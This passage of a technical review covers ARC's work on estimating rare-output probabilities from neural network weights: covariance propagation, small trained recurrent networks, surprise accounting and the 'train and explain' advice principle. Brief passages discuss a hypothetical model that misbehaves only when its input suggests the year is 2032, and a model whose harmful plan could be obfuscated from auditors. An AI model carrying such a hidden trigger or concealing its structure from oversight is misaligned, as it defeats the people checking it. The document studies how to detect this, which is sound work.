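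Their experiments give some direct evidence about the shape of trained activations. They fitted a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Using a Gaussian instead typically made the loss in their tuning runs about five times higher. They also found that a few positions in the unwhitened activations vary far more than the rest, as other researchers had reported for large models. Their method still treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent, and it can count activations that no actual text would produce. They attribute some severe underestimates, especially on hexadecimal strings, to a poor fit in the tails.

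Other recent work on rare outputs mostly addresses a different question. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) fix a prompt and estimate how often repeated sampling gives a harmful reply. They again use importance sampling, steering the model's activations to make harmful replies more common and then reweighting, which takes far fewer samples than plain sampling. Jones and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast how risks grow from a small test to wide deployment. As described, neither method derives its estimate from the weights.

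### Propagating through trained layers

In his undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu (2025) reports that the team also tried estimators based on covariance propagation while developing the benchmark. These were closer to the methods that later worked on random MLPs, but they "did not perform well in practice" because the true distributions of activations were highly non-Gaussian.

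This is the most direct test so far of covariance propagation on a trained language model, and the method failed. The thesis gives no figures for the failure, and training may not be the only cause. Wu says the problem was worst for inputs drawn from a small number of possibilities. If a neuron in the first layer reads one token from a list of 20, it takes at most 20 different values, whether its weights are random or trained. Running the same estimator on the same transformer before training would show how much of the failure came from the inputs and architecture, but nobody has published that comparison.

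Replacing the sampled data for one of QLD's two parts with a Gaussian didn't help either. The method could then give a nonzero estimate even if no recombined activation produced the target, but it did worse overall than standard QLD. Splitting activations into more than two parts would give even more combinations, but would require a further independence assumption for each extra part. Wu left this for future work, partly because the sorting shortcut works only for the two-part split.

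The thesis also describes an estimator that had some success on trained weights. Small recurrent networks, with 24 to 90 weights in the main experiments, read a few Gaussian random numbers and had to output the position of the second largest. A network's accuracy on any one input is either 0 or 1, and a tiny change in the weights almost never changes it, so ordinary gradient descent can't optimise accuracy directly. Researchers usually minimise cross-entropy instead, a smooth measure of how much probability the network gives to the right answer. Wu estimated the accuracy from the weights, which gives a smooth function that gradient ascent can increase.

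For three inputs, he could calculate the accuracy exactly. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear. His method divides the input space into regions by on/off pattern and by which numbers are largest and second largest, then adds up the probabilities of the regions where the answer is correct. He took a network with three hidden neurons that he had already trained on cross-entropy and raised its accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4% by optimising the exact accuracy. Of two alternative loss functions based on samples, one gained 0.93 percentage points and the other gained nothing.

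The number of regions grows exponentially. Eight inputs and six hidden neurons give $2^{48}$ on/off patterns. For larger networks, Wu therefore approximated the inputs in each region by a Gaussian, split every region in two at each ReLU, and kept only the 10,000 most probable regions. Optimising this estimate often gave more accurate networks than cross-entropy alone, though some sample-based loss functions did even better. The Gaussian approximation can give a positive probability to an event that never happens, as in Kuang and Lin's one-neuron example.

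This result is more encouraging for trained weights than the transformer result, because the estimate was good enough to improve already trained networks. The method doesn't rely on the weights being random, because it tracks which neurons are on together instead of assuming that their dependence is negligible. But it depends on features of this particular task, and 10,000 regions are a lot to track for fewer than 100 weights.

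### Back to random networks

In his October 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton explained why ARC moved to random MLPs. Importance sampling did better on the transformers than methods that use a model's internals, but ARC still had theoretical reasons to expect those methods to overtake it eventually, so it went "back to basics" with simpler models.

One of those reasons is that importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a hash function designed so that finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible. Treating the hash as random still gives the probability of a particular output, $1/2^{256}$. They also hope to train models to have lower estimated risks. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, the standard practice of finding bad inputs and training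 on them. An estimate from activations could provide a training signal even when nobody can find a bad input.

Hilton gave a more realistic example, a model that behaves well until its input suggests the year is 2032. Three separate neurons might respond to the president's name and two other details, and the model might misbehave only when all three are active. Testers who can't forge a convincing document from 2032 could randomise the details, and an estimator could be used to predict from the weights what would happen if all three neurons were active at once.

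Assuming independence is risky in this kind of case. If each of the three neurons is active on one input in a thousand, treating them as independent implies that all three are active together on one input in a billion. But if training has made them respond to the same evidence about the date, they could all be active together on one input in a thousand, and the estimate would be a million times too low. The estimator would have to account for what the neurons have in common.

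Hilton similarly said that trained models in general contain a lot of structure, all of which a mechanistic algorithm has to find and exploit, whereas he regards randomly initialised networks as having none. The group's first simplified problem was to estimate the probability that every output neuron of a single ReLU layer is on when the inputs are Gaussian. Their algorithm went through the neurons one at a time while keeping a polynomial approximation to the probability density, and they proved that its error shrinks with compute at least as fast as sampling's. They then worked on deeper random MLPs. When asked whether the transformer results meant that ARC did not yet have the right algorithm, Hilton agreed that the group had not shown mechanistic methods matching sampling "in realistic transformer settings".

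The move from trained language models to random networks also replaced discrete tokens with Gaussian inputs, and attention layers with plain MLPs. Each change makes activations easier to describe with a few cumulants, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from training.

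## Why are trained models with a few hundred parameters still hard?

The effect of training is easier to see in small networks trained on Gaussian inputs, because they need no text or attention layers. ARC has spent a long time on such networks. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* introduced a public collection of recurrent networks and transformers trained on simple algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but did not succeed.

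### The task

The networks ARC has studied longest find the position of the second largest of several independent standard Gaussian numbers, a task from Gabriel Wu's thesis. For the list 0.3, 1.2, −0.5, 0.9, the correct answer is the fourth position. An estimator has to predict how often the network answers correctly.

Each network reads one number at a time and updates $d$ hidden values by the same rule at every step:

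$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t\right),\qquad h_0=0.$$

After processing the last of the $n$ numbers, the network multiplies the hidden values by a third matrix, $W^{oh}$, to get one score for each position, and its answer is the position with the highest score. The whole network has $d+d^2+nd$ parameters, which is 10 for two neurons and two inputs, 32 for four neurons and three inputs, and 432 for sixteen neurons and ten inputs.

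### Ten parameters

With only two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. ARC found weights, all equal to $+1$ or $-1$, that always give the right answer. At the first step, the two neurons split $x_0$ into its positive and negative parts, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. At the second step, the network recovers $x_0$ by subtracting one part from the other, and the neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$. Their difference, $x_1-x_0$, is the score for the first position, and the second position gets the opposite score. So the network picks the first position exactly when $x_0$ is smaller.

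The trained network does almost the same thing. Its ReLUs divide the input plane into six wedges, and within each wedge the difference between the two scores has the form $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, with positive coefficients that vary from wedge to wedge. In four of the wedges, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. The other two contain the diagonal $x_0=x_1$, where the right answer changes. In those two, the network is right on every input only if $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equal, and they agree to about 1 part in 2,048.

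Because of this small mismatch, the line where the network changes its answer lies at a slight angle to the diagonal. The slivers between the two lines cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of $2\pi$, so the network should be wrong on about one input in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. This calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling takes about 13,000 runs on average to find one mistake.

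### Surprise accounting

ARC regards an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, but an accurate estimate isn't always a good explanation. Someone could check every wedge of a much larger network and learn nothing about why it works. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) therefore describes a second test, which adds up two quantities, both in bits: how many coincidences the explanation relies on, and how surprising the model's behaviour remains to someone who knows the explanation.

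For example, a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs outputs "true" in all 256 cases. Without any explanation, that is 256 bits of surprise, one for each case. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" on three quarters of random inputs, adds one bit of explanation and brings the total of explanation and surprise down to about 107 bits. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other half adds another 22 bits of explanation and removes the remaining surprise, so the total is 23 bits.

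ARC considers a model fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. For the 10-parameter network, it counts 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger than 1 in size. It adds 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four safe wedges. The near-equality of the coefficients in the other two wedges adds 11 bits per wedge, or 22 bits, bringing the total to 40.

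ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal. But nobody has measured that amount. The only firm limit on it is the total size of the weights, which is 320 bits if each weight takes 32, so the claim of full understanding depends partly on judgement.

### Thirty-two parameters

The network with four neurons and three inputs is right 98.5% of the time. ARC analysed it in much the same way, but used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. The hand-built two-neuron network has an exact symmetry. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the two neurons and reverses the scores, so checking half the plane is enough. In a trained network, the two halves match only approximately, so treating them as identical saves work but adds some error.

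ARC made two estimates, using different symmetries and different amounts of compute, and reports that they roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than in the 10-parameter case. The analysis was good enough for ARC to build an improved version of the network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

### The 432-parameter network

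With sixteen neurons and ten steps, there are up to $2^{160}$ combinations of neurons being on or off. Most of these never occur, but there are still far too many left to check one by one. Checking them would also fail surprise accounting, because the checks would take far more bits than the roughly 14,000 that the weights occupy.

ARC instead looked for neurons with a recognisable job. Neurons 2 and 4 take almost no input from the other fourteen. Let $a$ and $b$ be their values. If one rounds their weights to whole numbers, reading a new number $x$ changes them to

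$$a'=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\qquad b'=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-b).$$

Let $m=a+b$. Neuron 2 becomes $m$, and neuron 4 becomes the amount by which $x$ exceeds $m$, or zero if it doesn't. Their new sum is the larger of $m$ and $x$. So their sum is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative.

Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 computes how far the newest number falls below the largest so far. Neuron 6 computes the same thing but leaves out the previous number, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. With the rounded weights and the inputs 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, the five neurons take these values:

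| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

In the last row, adding 0.3 back to neuron 6 gives 0.5, the largest number when 1.2 is left out. A maximum that leaves out one position is useful for this task because it differs from the overall maximum only if that position held the largest number, in which case it equals the second largest. ARC extended the pattern to build a 22-neuron network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

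The trained network has only 16 neurons and is right 95.3% of the time, so it can't be a copy of the hand-built one. Most of its other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC has not matched them to neurons in its own construction. ARC also hasn't tracked the error from rounding the weights, which matters more for the more complicated neurons. It can therefore describe part of what the network does but can't calculate the network's accuracy from that description.

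### How accurate an estimate has to be

ARC's challenge is to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, with a mean squared error no larger than sampling's for the same compute. Each sampled input is either right or wrong, so with $N$ samples the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.953\times0.047}{N}},$$

or about 0.2 percentage points for 10,000 samples. One run of the network takes roughly 2,600 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 26 million, which an ordinary laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

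At this precision, small omissions matter. In the formulas for the five neurons, the maximum never drops below zero, so the formulas can't represent a negative second-largest number. The second-largest of ten Gaussian inputs is negative about 1.1% of the time. An estimator that misjudged all of those cases would be off by five times sampling's standard error from them alone.

Near-ties are more common. In about 4% of lists, the second-largest number is within 0.01 of the largest or the third largest. In those cases, the answer can depend on the small errors in the weights that ARC's analysis rounds away.

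A single good guess wouldn't meet the challenge, since anyone can now guess 95.3%. ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy substantially, then averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. This takes little compute, but the noise also disturbs the precise weight settings that make the trained network difficult. ARC considers averaging over networks trained from different random starting points better, though it takes more compute, and provides five more networks with the same architecture.

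The estimate also has to be mechanistic, which rules out training thousands of these networks, measuring the accuracy of each by sampling, and fitting a formula that predicts accuracy from the weights. Hilton says it is hard to design a public contest around trained MLPs because entrants could use a lot of compute beforehand to fit such formulas, which mechanistic methods would struggle to beat.

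### Where covariance propagation goes wrong

Covariance propagation fails even on ARC's hand-built two-neuron network. To estimate accuracy, it has to track the true difference $x_0-x_1$ along with the network's scores and estimate how often their signs agree. The first error is in the covariance between the positive and negative parts of $x_0$. The true value is about −0.16, but the method keeps only the first term of the series and gets −0.25. When the network recombines the two parts, the result should have the same variance as $x_0$, which is 1, but the method gives 1.18.

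The method makes the same mistake at the second step. It ends up estimating the magnitude of the correlation between the score and the true difference as 0.88 instead of 1. For jointly Gaussian quantities, that implies an accuracy of 84%, but this network's actual accuracy is 100%.

Kuang and Lin's exact covariance formula fully fixes this example, giving 100%, because the recombined quantities here are Gaussian. In the larger network, every later step depends on the running maxima, which aren't Gaussian.

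The theory behind cumulant propagation gives little reason for optimism either. Wu and colleagues rely on averaging over many neurons, and this network has only 16. With random weights, two neurons in a layer of width 16 would typically have a correlation of about 0.25, compared with 0.06 at width 256. Counting the ten steps as ten layers gives a depth-to-width ratio of 0.625, five times that in Phase 1 of ARC's contest, where cumulant methods already struggled. The error factor conjectured by Wu and colleagues, $(L/n)^K$, is then 0.39 at $K=2$ and still 0.15 at $K=4$. These figures are only a rough guide, since the conjecture is about MLPs with fresh random weights in each layer.

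The proof also assumes that each weight matrix is independent of the activations that enter it. A recurrent network uses the same matrix at every step, so from the second step on, the matrix acts on activations it produced, and the assumption fails even before training.

Reuse also affects how errors build up. Suppose the weights that store the running maximum are 0.98 instead of 1. A maximum that arrives at the first step shrinks by 17% over the next nine steps. If nine different layers each had an independent error of 2%, the errors would partly cancel and typically total about 6%.

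### Smallness and training

These networks are both very small and trained, and we can't tell from ARC's difficulty with them which property is the cause. Narrow random MLPs also remain an open problem for Wu and colleagues, so the existing methods might fail on a random recurrent network with 16 neurons too.

ARC could analyse the 10-parameter network because six wedges are easy to check. As a network grows, the number of regions quickly becomes unmanageable, but averages over neurons don't become reliable until the network is much wider. The 432-parameter network seems to have too many regions to list and too few neurons for the central limit theorem to help much.

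Training adds further difficulties by tuning the weights so that large quantities nearly cancel, as in the two wedges along the diagonal, and by giving particular neurons specific roles. But these roles can also make analysis easier. For example, a pair of neurons that computes a running maximum would be very unlikely to appear in a network with independent random weights, and an estimator given a description of the pair could replace two neurons over ten steps with one simple formula. The matching sampling principle allows an estimator to receive such advice.

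A direct test would keep the architecture fixed and vary only the weights. One could run the same estimator on random recurrent networks with 16 neurons, on the trained ones, and on several mixtures of the two, and compare its error with that of sampling. The estimator would have to target something like the average score for each position rather than accuracy, since a random network's accuracy is close to chance. ARC's noisy copies are a step in this direction, but ARC proposes them to measure error, not to separate these causes.

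### Proving a bound instead

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem by proving lower bounds on the accuracy of small trained transformers. Unlike a mechanistic estimate, which may be too high or too low, a proven lower bound can't overstate the accuracy. ARC funded the project, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

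The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied have one attention layer and are trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has about 8,300 parameters, nearly 20 times as many as ARC's 432-parameter network, but there are only about 17 million possible inputs, so the models could be run on all of them. The average accuracy of 151 trained models was 99.92%.

That exhaustive check takes about $2^{47}$ operations. To shorten it, they used what they had learned about how the models work. The attention layer gives each number roughly 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies the number with the most weight. They also proved that a model must be right on a list if it is right on certain related lists with at most three different numbers. Checking only those lists takes about $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer, and proves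 an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

Shorter proofs gave much weaker results. A proof with about $2^{21}$ operations guaranteed only 70%, or 35% without a technique for handling sums more carefully. The loss comes from the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out, because a proof has to assume that all the small errors from those parts combine in the worst possible way.

In one model, a single direction, about 620 times stronger than the next, dominates the matrix that determines attention between numbers. Keeping only that direction introduces little error. But the matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the resulting bound on accuracy was useless.

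ARC takes this as a reason to estimate such errors instead of bounding them. Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic estimate for the same model that roughly follows the $2^{25}$-operation proof but approximates the leftover terms. According to ARC, it came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. Gross and colleagues also suggest that future work move from worst-case to typical-case guarantees.

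This is a limited success for heuristic estimation on a trained network. ARC compared the estimate with the proven bounds, which is a much easier standard than sampling. A thousand random inputs would typically give this model's accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points. The analysis was also specific to one task. The model has a single attention layer, so errors have little opportunity to accumulate, whereas in the 432-parameter network they can accumulate over ten steps.

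### Progress since January 2026

ARC wrote that it would consider matching sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo models "a major research breakthrough". It had not done so by August, when Paul Christiano (2026) announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was returning to lead the organisation. In a reply below the post, he wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us" and ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks."

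This seems to conflict with ARC's claim to understand the two smallest examples. The likely explanation is that researchers analysed those two by hand, while Christiano was describing a search for general methods that can handle larger models by using more compute. He added that ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training. He also doubts that existing interpretability methods can explain any of these models in ARC's sense.

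The 432-parameter challenge has no verified solution. Readers of ARC's post have described more of the network's behaviour, partly by fitting patterns to its activations. Hilton asked one of them to turn the analysis into an estimate of accuracy, and pointed out that this would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. In a comment posted by September 2026, he called the progress in these replies "fairly marginal" and said he couldn't recall any other work on these models in the previous six months. One person claims to have calculated the accuracy exactly, but the code is private and nobody has confirmed the result.

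## Can an estimator be told what training has built?

The matching sampling principle allows an estimator to receive advice about a trained network's structure, such as the running maximum in ARC's 432-parameter network. ARC also calls this advice an explanation, but people don't have to be able to understand it. For a real model, ARC expects the advice to be a formal object that the estimator takes as input along with the weights, and that may be as large and unreadable as the model itself.

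A small logic circuit illustrates how advice can improve an estimate. The circuit reads three random bits and outputs 1 when two conditions hold: $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1. An estimator that treats the conditions as independent multiplies their probabilities, 1/4 each, and puts the probability of outputting 1 at 1/16. The correct probability is 1/8, because both conditions use $x_2$. Advice that identifies the shared bit corrects the estimate without running the circuit.

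Advice should describe a network's structure and leave out facts that hold only by chance. Suppose a network reads 100 bits, only the first ten affect its output, and it happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 settings of those ten. The advice should record that the other 90 bits don't matter. The 49% arises by chance, so the estimator has to find it by checking the 1,024 cases. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to detect the difference from 50%. If there is time for only 512 checks, the estimator counts half of the unchecked cases as 1s, and its squared error is typically about a quarter of that from sampling with 512 runs.

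### The "train and explain" principle

The strong form of the matching sampling principle is only that good advice exists for every set of weights. Advice is little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" form, in which a second process builds the advice while the network trains.

The training algorithm $T$ turns a random seed $s$, which fixes the initial weights and the choice of training examples, into finished weights $T(s)$. The explaining algorithm $E$ receives the same seed, so it can follow every step of training. It produces advice $E(s)$ in at most a constant multiple of the time that $T$ takes. The estimator $G$ then receives the weights, the advice, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a context $c$, which is a part of the network's input that stays fixed while the rest, $x$, varies. It must meet three requirements:

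1. It runs in time $O(\mathrm{Time}(M)/\varepsilon^2)$, about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
2. On average over seeds and contexts, its squared error is no larger than that of sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs:

$$\mathbb E_{c,s}\Big[\big(G(T(s),E(s),c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_{c,s}\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big].$$

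3. It is mechanistic, in ARC's informal sense.

If explaining takes as long as training, the total time doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The $O$ notation would also allow a much larger constant factor.

The random context $c$ prevents $E$ from writing the answer into the advice in advance. If the estimator always had to answer the same question about a network, $E$ could sample the network and write the average into the advice, and $G$ could print it. That would satisfy the time and error requirements without explaining anything. With a random context, $E$ has to finish the advice before $c$ is drawn. If $c$ is 100 bits long, there are about $10^{30}$ possible questions, far too many for a table of answers.

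ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts, because a context could encode an arbitrary program, and advice that doesn't depend on $c$ can't explain a program that only $c$ specifies. But an estimator could then satisfy the principle while failing badly on one context in a billion. ARC is interested in rare failures, so it also has to hope that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere will do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure.

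The principle also doesn't require the estimator to check the advice. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. By following the search, $E$ can record that the weights were chosen for their unusually high average output, but there may be no short argument that confirms this from the weights alone. ARC calculates that an estimator without such unverifiable claims would need longer by a factor of the size of the network, or a billion times longer for a billion parameters. ARC considers checking unnecessary because the accuracy guarantee already covers the average over seeds. $E$ must therefore be correct, since any mistake in the advice passes into the estimate.

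### A trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network, reported in *Competing with sampling*, concerns an MLP with $n_0$ standard Gaussian inputs, one very wide hidden layer of $n_1$ neurons, and a single output:

$$M(x)=\psi(f(x)),\qquad f(x)=v^\top\phi(Wx).$$

The first-layer weights $W$ stay random, and training changes only the second-layer weights $v$. The final activation function $\psi$ makes the problem hard. Since the inputs are Gaussian, the mean of $f$ is easy to calculate exactly, but the mean of $\psi(f)$ depends on the whole distribution of $f$, including the high-order cumulants that a trained $v$ can make large.

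Suppose, for example, that training has produced $f(x)=x^\top A x$ for a symmetric matrix $A$. In suitable coordinates, $f$ is a sum of squares of independent standard Gaussians, each multiplied by an eigenvalue of $A$. Its cumulants are

$$\kappa_2=2\,\mathrm{tr}(A^2),\qquad \kappa_3=8\,\mathrm{tr}(A^3),\qquad \kappa_4=48\,\mathrm{tr}(A^4),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(A^k)$ is the sum of the $k$-th powers of the eigenvalues. Let there be 100 inputs, and fix the variance at 2, so the squared eigenvalues sum to 1. The function might depend equally on all 100 directions, with every eigenvalue equal to 0.1, or on one direction only, with one eigenvalue equal to 1 and the rest zero.

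| Property of $f$ | 100 equal eigenvalues | One eigenvalue | Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Third cumulant | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Fourth cumulant | 0.48 | 48 | 0 |
| Average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(f-\mathbb E[f])$ | 0.563 | 0.484 | 0.564 |
| Chance that $f$ is over 3 standard deviations above its mean | 0.35% | 2.2% | 0.13% |

When the eigenvalues are equal, the Gaussian approximation to the ReLU average is off by 0.2%. With one eigenvalue, the approximation overestimates the average by 17% and underestimates the tail probability by a factor of 16.

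Tracking a few more cumulants doesn't solve this. Cumulants of different orders can be compared fairly by dividing the $k$-th one by $k!$ and by the $k$-th power of the standard deviation. On that scale, the cumulants shrink roughly tenfold with each order when there are 100 equal eigenvalues, so an estimator can safely stop early. With one eigenvalue, they grow from 0.47 at order three to 0.67 at order six, so no stopping point is safe. Widening the hidden layer wouldn't help either, because $f$ would still be the same function.

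ARC's proposed remedy is to describe $f$ directly by expanding it in Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian inputs and in one variable begin $1$, $x$, $x^2-1$. The coefficients of degree $d$ form a tensor, a table with $d$ indices and $n_0^d$ entries. In the quadratic example, the degree-0 coefficient is $\mathrm{tr}(A)$, the degree-2 tensor is $A$, and the rest are zero.

The cumulants of $f$ are sums of contractions of these tensors. A contraction multiplies entries of several tensors together and sums over the indices they share, as in

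$$\mathrm{tr}(A^3)=\sum_{i,j,k}A_{ij}A_{jk}A_{ki}.$$

The factor of 8 in the third cumulant is the number of ways to link three copies of $A$ into a loop. A general $f$ has tensors of every degree, and there are infinitely many ways to link them. The estimator therefore has to obtain the tensors and then approximate an infinite sum.

ARC supplies the tensors to the estimator as advice. The advice may be about as long as the list of $n_1$ trained weights, and ARC finds that this is enough room if the target accuracy is no better than $n_1$ samples would give. With 100 inputs, the degree-two tensor has 10,000 entries and the degree-three tensor has a million, so both fit if the hidden layer has a few million neurons.

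ARC also believes that a second process could learn the tensors alongside gradient descent. This is plausible because $f$ is linear in $v$, so each change in $v$ produces a proportional change in every tensor. But the obvious way to update the degree-3 tensor goes through every entry for each neuron, which with 100 inputs takes about 10,000 times as much arithmetic as running the network once. The process would need a faster method, and the report doesn't describe one.

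ARC had only partly solved the problem of the infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the algorithm has time to add up enough terms by brute force. For a hidden layer that is large but not enormous, ARC needs a faster way to contract the tensors and a way to recognise terms that are too small to matter. To recognise those terms, it proposes using the operator norm, which for a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. A term can be large only if every tensor in it has a large norm, so the algorithm can drop a term as soon as it finds a tensor with a small norm. In the quadratic example, the norm of $A$ is 0.1 when the eigenvalues are equal and 1 when there is only one, so long loops of $A$ matter only in the second case.

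This use of advice is looser than the formal principle allows. ARC treats the random first layer $W$ as the context, so the advice shouldn't depend on it, but the tensors describe $f$, which depends on both $W$ and $v$. Once advice may depend on $W$, the formal rule no longer excludes advice that contains the average being estimated, and only informal judgement can distinguish such advice from a legitimate tensor.

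ARC's list of posts includes no follow-up on this problem since the 2025 report. Even a full solution would cover only a narrow case. The possible next steps ARC names are deeper networks, hidden layers of ordinary width, training both layers, and other input distributions. ARC also doesn't know whether the finished algorithm would be faster than sampling in practice.

### Structure plus randomness

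ARC has ideas for fully trained networks but no algorithm. The most modest idea is to keep cumulant propagation and use the advice as a list of exceptions. The sign triples described earlier show why this list could be short. About 75 million triples are possible among 768 activations, but only 256 of them carry the third-order dependence. Naming one triple takes about 26 bits, so the whole list takes fewer than 7,000 bits, while a table of every third cumulant would have tens of millions of entries.

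ARC suggests updating such advice at every gradient step. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, with the random network as the base case and the update rule as the inductive step. The rule would have to detect when a gradient step makes some higher-order dependence important and add that dependence to the advice, using about as much compute as the step itself. Nobody has written down such a rule for a network whose hidden layers are trained.

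A more ambitious idea is to replace the distribution the estimator assumes for the weights. A trained network is not a typical draw from independent Gaussians, but it might be typical of another distribution. In the simplest version, each weight matrix is the sum of a structured part, which the advice describes exactly, and random noise. For a 256-by-256 matrix, a structured part of rank one takes 512 numbers to describe, instead of 65,536 for the whole matrix. The estimator would calculate with the structured part and average over the noise.

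However, the part of a trained matrix that looks random may depend on the structured part and contain learned information. A richer distribution could include this dependence, but ARC would then need an estimator that works on average over that distribution.

This is difficult even for the much simpler problem of random planes cutting a sphere. ARC solved that problem for planes whose defining vectors are independent and equally likely to point in any direction. It believes it can also handle vectors that share a common mean $\mu$ and have extra variance along $\mu$. As of 2025, it had no solution for a general covariance matrix, and it didn't know whether planes produced by a learning algorithm would require advice. A learned weight distribution for a deep network would be far more complicated than any of these cases.

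### Compression and sophistication

One way to look for structure without knowing its form in advance is to look for a shorter description of the weights. The length of the shortest program that outputs the weights is their Kolmogorov complexity. A counting argument shows that if an estimator fails on a network's weights but on few other possible settings, those weights are compressible. For example, if the estimator fails on only one in a million settings, a program can specify any failing setting by its position in the list of failures, which takes about 20 bits fewer than writing out the weights.

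Such a description is useless in practice, because recovering the weights from it means searching every possible setting. ARC therefore considers only efficient compressions, which are short programs that rebuild the weights in time proportional to the number of weights and then run the network. Its plan has two steps. The first is to find an estimator that needs no advice and works on everything that has no efficient compression. The second is to take a compressible network, supply its compressed program as advice, and apply the estimator to that program. If the advice is incompressible, the estimate should be accurate.

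This plan needs an estimator that works on programs in general, not just on random MLPs, because the compressed object is a program that builds an MLP and then runs it. This is one reason ARC is interested in random recurrent networks, since a recurrent network can carry out any computation. The plan also needs a way to find the compression during training, and ARC says it is unclear whether that is possible.

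Winer suggests using sophistication, rather than Kolmogorov complexity, to separate structure from randomness. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a string. A string of a million random bits has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million, but there is nothing to explain about it. Sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that defines a set in which the string is a typical member. If every random bit in a million-bit string appears twice in a row, the Kolmogorov complexity is about 500,000 bits. The sophistication is tiny, because the rule "every bit appears twice" defines the set and the remaining 500,000 bits look random. An estimator needs the rule because it identifies the distribution to average over. With the rule, the estimator could treat a worst-case network as a typical draw from a learned distribution.

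Computing time complicates this too. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce its weights exactly, but running that program repeats the whole of training. Longer descriptions might take less time to unpack. Winer guesses that useful advice could be a sequence of such descriptions, each longer and quicker to unpack than the last, though he describes this part of ARC's programme as full of half-baked thoughts.

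### One-way functions and obfuscation

ARC doesn't think the compression plan works quite as stated. Its counterexample is a network that first computes a one-way function of its own weights and then behaves according to the result. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert.

For example, suppose the result is 256 bits long and is all zeros. Only about one set of weights in $2^{256}$ would give that result, so it is a very strong regularity, and it might completely change the network's behaviour. But the weights can still look random. They have a short description, such as "the first set of weights that gives all zeros", but rebuilding them from it would take an infeasibly long search. An efficient compression of the weights would therefore miss the regularity, although compressing the function's output would reveal it immediately.

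The fix is easy in this example because the result depends only on the weights, so the estimator can compute it once and detect the zeros. A general method would have to look for structure in everything the network computes, and ARC hasn't said how to define an adequate compression in that case.

Cryptography raises a more serious problem for anyone who sees only the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. Winer infers that someone could hide the algorithm inside a neural network so well that its code would reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Analysing the finished weights would then be hopeless in the worst case.

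ARC proposes running the explaining process alongside training, so that it records each structure the network acquires before later steps can obscure it. If a model learns a chemical fact that no human knows and uses it in a harmful plan, the advice should also contain that fact, which can then raise the estimated risk. Winer accepts that this loosely amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest.

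Watching training would help against obfuscation that arises as the network learns, and there is no evidence that ordinary gradient descent produces anything close to cryptographic obfuscation. But this requires access to the training run. An auditor who receives only the finished model has to trust the developer's record of training, and the estimator is not designed to verify the advice it is given. The plan also assumes that structure is easy to recognise as it forms, which nobody has shown for even a small deep network.

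### The no-coincidence principle

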